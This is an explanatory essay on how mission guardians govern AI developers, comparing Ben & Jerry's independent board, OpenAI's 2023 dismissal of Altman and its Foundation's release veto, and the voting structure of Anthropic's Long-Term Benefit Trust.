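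That leaves the attorneys general as the most likely plaintiffs. They would have to prove what the directors were thinking, and a board with good lawyers would record a discussion of the mission in its minutes and leave out the share price. They would also need to learn of the decision in time. The 21-day notice covers changes to OpenAI's mission and control, not the release of a model, so officials might not hear about a release until it was public unless the subject came up at a quarterly meeting.

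## Bodies that can override investors

A lawsuit over OpenAI's safety rule would come after its directors had acted, and the plaintiff would have to prove their motives. A company can avoid both problems by changing who chooses the directors. Suppose four of Northgate's seven directors vote to release a dangerous model because it will raise the share price. Someone with the power to replace those four could do so without going to court, proving bad faith or showing that the company suffered a loss. In an ordinary corporation, only the stockholders have that power, and they gain from the higher price.

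Anthropic and OpenAI have each given much of this power to a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that can put the company's mission above investors' returns. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, found only one earlier example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Foundations and trusts control other companies too, but with less conflict between the mission and investors' returns. Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors, and the missions of the bodies that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk fit well with making money.

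Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because founders, staff and investors all press them to put profit first. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but worry more that guardians will do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and a company cannot tie their pay to the benefit they bring society, because that benefit has no share price. Guardians with a bad plan may therefore cause what the paper calls "double trouble" by pursuing it until they have harmed investors and set back their own mission.

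### Ben & Jerry's and its Israeli license

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value, and in 2000 the conglomerate Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual 11-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine directors chose one another and their successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

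Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had primary responsibility for the company's "historical social mission" and for the integrity of the brand, and they could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. A decision about a license could fall within both Unilever's authority and the directors'.

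For two decades the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, according to the directors, their objections persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. They first disagreed publicly over Avi Zinger, who had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and the directors wanted those sales to stop. Israeli law apparently prevented Zinger from refusing to sell there while selling in Israel.

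In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this promise against the directors' wishes, and they sent NBC their own statement.

Counterboycotts followed, and several states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave Zinger everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. The directors sued, but the sales continued. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. That December, Ben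 & Jerry's introduced term limits that removed Anuradha Mittal as chair of the board, a position she had held since 2018.

The directors' defeat is well documented. After the announcement, Zinger no longer needed Ben & Jerry's consent to go on selling after 2022.

The dispute's cost to investors is far less certain. Three days after the announcement, Unilever warned that rising costs would squeeze its profit margin. In January 2022 its shares fell sharply again when investors learned that it had bid £50 billion for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business. The six-month figure includes both events. Fried and Reiter also list the resignation of Unilever's chief executive among the consequences, but that too came after the failed bid. The paper discloses that Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

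The reason for the failure is also debatable. Fried and Reiter blame the guardians' freedom. They argue that Israel had nothing to do with the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainable farming and growth hormones in milk, and that a boycott was hardly "nonpartisan", as the company's articles required. But one could equally blame the guardians' lack of power. Had they been able to override the company's owner, Unilever, they would have let the license lapse, but Unilever ran the business and used that position to defeat them within a year.

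### Four days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had a much stronger legal position in 2023. The directors of the nonprofit owed legal duties to its mission, and they controlled the subsidiary in which Microsoft and others had invested. The investors had no vote on who sat on the board. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, states that the organization's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but it is not a certificate of incorporation, and members of the public could not sue to enforce it.

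On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the power to do this, but within days about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

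The board could decide who ran OpenAI, but it could not make people work there or fund it. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with 70 employees while Altman and the other 700 built similar systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could stop them. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to much of its technology. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had a reason to give in.

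A guardian with a narrow power over releases might achieve more than one that can only change the people in charge. Altman was popular with OpenAI's staff, many of whom were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. An order to delay one model by three months would threaten them much less than losing him, so fewer would be likely to resign over it.

Fried and Reiter see this as double trouble again, because investors nearly lost everything and researchers whom the paper counts among the most safety-minded, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. The danger to investors is plain from the number of employees who threatened to leave, but the harm to safety is harder to establish. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown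 in trust, not concern about AI safety. OpenAI's new directors had commissioned that review, so it does not settle the matter. A board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it will also struggle to oversee safety. Still, if the review is right, the directors were not trying to stop a particular danger. Nobody can know whether the researchers would have stayed if the board had not dismissed Altman, and Fried and Reiter claim only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

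### The OpenAI Foundation's powers now

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI Group but appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. It can also veto major transactions, and its safety committee can halt a release. In May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had sued over its departure from its nonprofit origins.

The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. When Fried and Reiter described the structure, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for people with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, now sit only on the Foundation's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Christiano, an AI alignment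 researcher, joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee would have to overrule that decision, and any members who also served on the company's board would be overruling an executive they work with regularly.

Fried told Gioino that these guardians are hardly more constrained than those of 2023. He does not expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, partly because, he says, Altman selected the current board. But he thinks a structure like this should be judged over decades, since later directors may be less agreeable. At Ben & Jerry's, the trouble began after 21 years.

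### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot halt a release. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trust can advise the company, but its main power is to elect and remove directors.

The trust has five seats for trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. In late October 2026 there were four trustees: Neil Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the trust; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; national security expert Richard Fontaine; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

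The votes of everyone else depend on which of five classes of stock they hold. Anthropic describes the classes in its prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote a share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
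| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

Shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote, which the founders win if they agree among themselves. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are generally cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A stock. According to Anthropic (2026), buyers at the listing paid $83 each for 1.127 billion Class A shares, or about $93.5 billion in total. Those shares did not give them enough votes to fill any board seat against the founders' wishes.

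Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic but have no ordinary vote. Google and several other investors also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their supply contracts give them rights that their shares do not. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

The trust has less control over the board than four of seven seats would normally give it. Its appointees first became a majority on April 14, 2026, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion. By October one of its four seats was empty, so its appointees were three of the six serving directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force early that month let the chief executive break a tie.

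The trust also has less control over one of its four seats, called the "designated" seat. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee. The trust can therefore fill three seats freely, the founders can fill three, and employees may decide who holds the seventh.

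### Who could end the trust

Accounts from before the October filing describe investors as having final authority over the trust. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that a supermajority of stockholders could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, though the full terms were not public. They called this a "kill switch" and thought it made Anthropic's structure safer for investors than OpenAI's, because trustees who knew they could lose their positions would avoid going too far. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post from the blog AI Lab Watch, had concluded from the same provision that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

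Shortly before the listing, the company's charter gave stockholders no way to dissolve the trust. loops found that converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes, and inferred that any power stockholders had to dissolve the trust must be in the private agreement that governs it.

Because of the founders' new share, outside investors may no longer have the power to end the trust. If ending it takes a supermajority in a general vote, investors cannot do it without the founders, because everyone except the founders holds only 49.9% of the votes. The founders could not do it alone either. They would need about a third of the Class A votes at a two-thirds threshold, and about half at a three-quarters threshold. Investors could end the trust without the founders only through a separate vote in which the founders'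 share did not count.

The trust could also ordinarily block a charter amendment that would reduce the powers of its Class T stock. Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on any such amendment, and the trust is the only holder of Class T stock.

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. The employee vote on the designated director fits Mowshowitz's reading, since the trust would lose its majority if it lost that seat. But overruling the trust on one director differs from abolishing it, and neither writer specifies what vote abolishing it would take. The clearest change is that the day-to-day power to restrain the trustees, which in May seemed to belong to investors, now belongs mainly to the founders and staff.

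The arrangement is not meant to be permanent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* carries a Reuters report that, under the filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit if the Class T stock passed to someone else or ceased to exist. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

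### Too weak or too free

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that the profit motive will gradually weaken both structures. Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" with takeover bids in mind. The chapter argues that AI developers have protected themselves against stockholders but not against "superstakeholders," who can also push for profit. These are employees paid in stock and technology companies that provide both money and computing power. The chapter's main evidence is that Microsoft and OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023, although neither had a vote on the board.

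On this view, Anthropic's employee vote is a weak point, because it gives a formal say to people whose wealth depends on the share price. This is a serious objection, but some of the employees who spoke to Mills in November 2026 wanted their companies to stop training more powerful models.

Fried and Reiter would let investors dismiss guardians who go too far. If the main danger is drift, that remedy would make things worse, and a company should instead give guardians more power and reduce stockholders' influence. The same company could have both problems. Its guardians might let small compromises pass for years, then react so drastically that staff and investors unite against them.

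Three companies are too few to show which danger is greater. Fried and Reiter stress that both companies with guardians whom investors could not remove, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had a public meltdown. Measured over time, that is two meltdowns in about 25 years of operation. Neither count includes the times guardians quietly improved a decision, as the Ben & Jerry's directors say they did in Waterbury, or quietly gave way, so long periods of calm are consistent with both theories.

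A refusal that cost the company a lot of money would be more informative. Suppose OpenAI's safety committee halted a model that Altman wanted to release. If the halt held and the staff stayed, that would be evidence against both theories. If the committee backed down after employees threatened to leave, that would support the drift theory. If the halt held but the researchers took their work to a less careful company, that would support Fried and Reiter's theory. Years without a halt would suggest drift only if the committee's own experts had recommended one. Outsiders would need the committee's records to know whether they had, and Aprill pointed out to Stokel-Walker that OpenAI does not have to publish much.

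Google and Meta, which have no guardians, can also be compared with OpenAI. If safety researchers left all three companies at about the same rate after 2023, and for similar reasons, the failed dismissal of Altman probably did less damage than Fried and Reiter believe. A much higher rate at OpenAI would support their view, though OpenAI's faster growth might also explain the difference.

Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies a guardian. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose a guardian that investors cannot remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two developers would help the public much while competitors could take the business those developers turned down. Anthropic's trust has not yet had a public conflict with the company. The hardest test of its independence would be an attempt to replace the designated director against the wishes of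 both the founders and the employees, because the trust could lose that vote.
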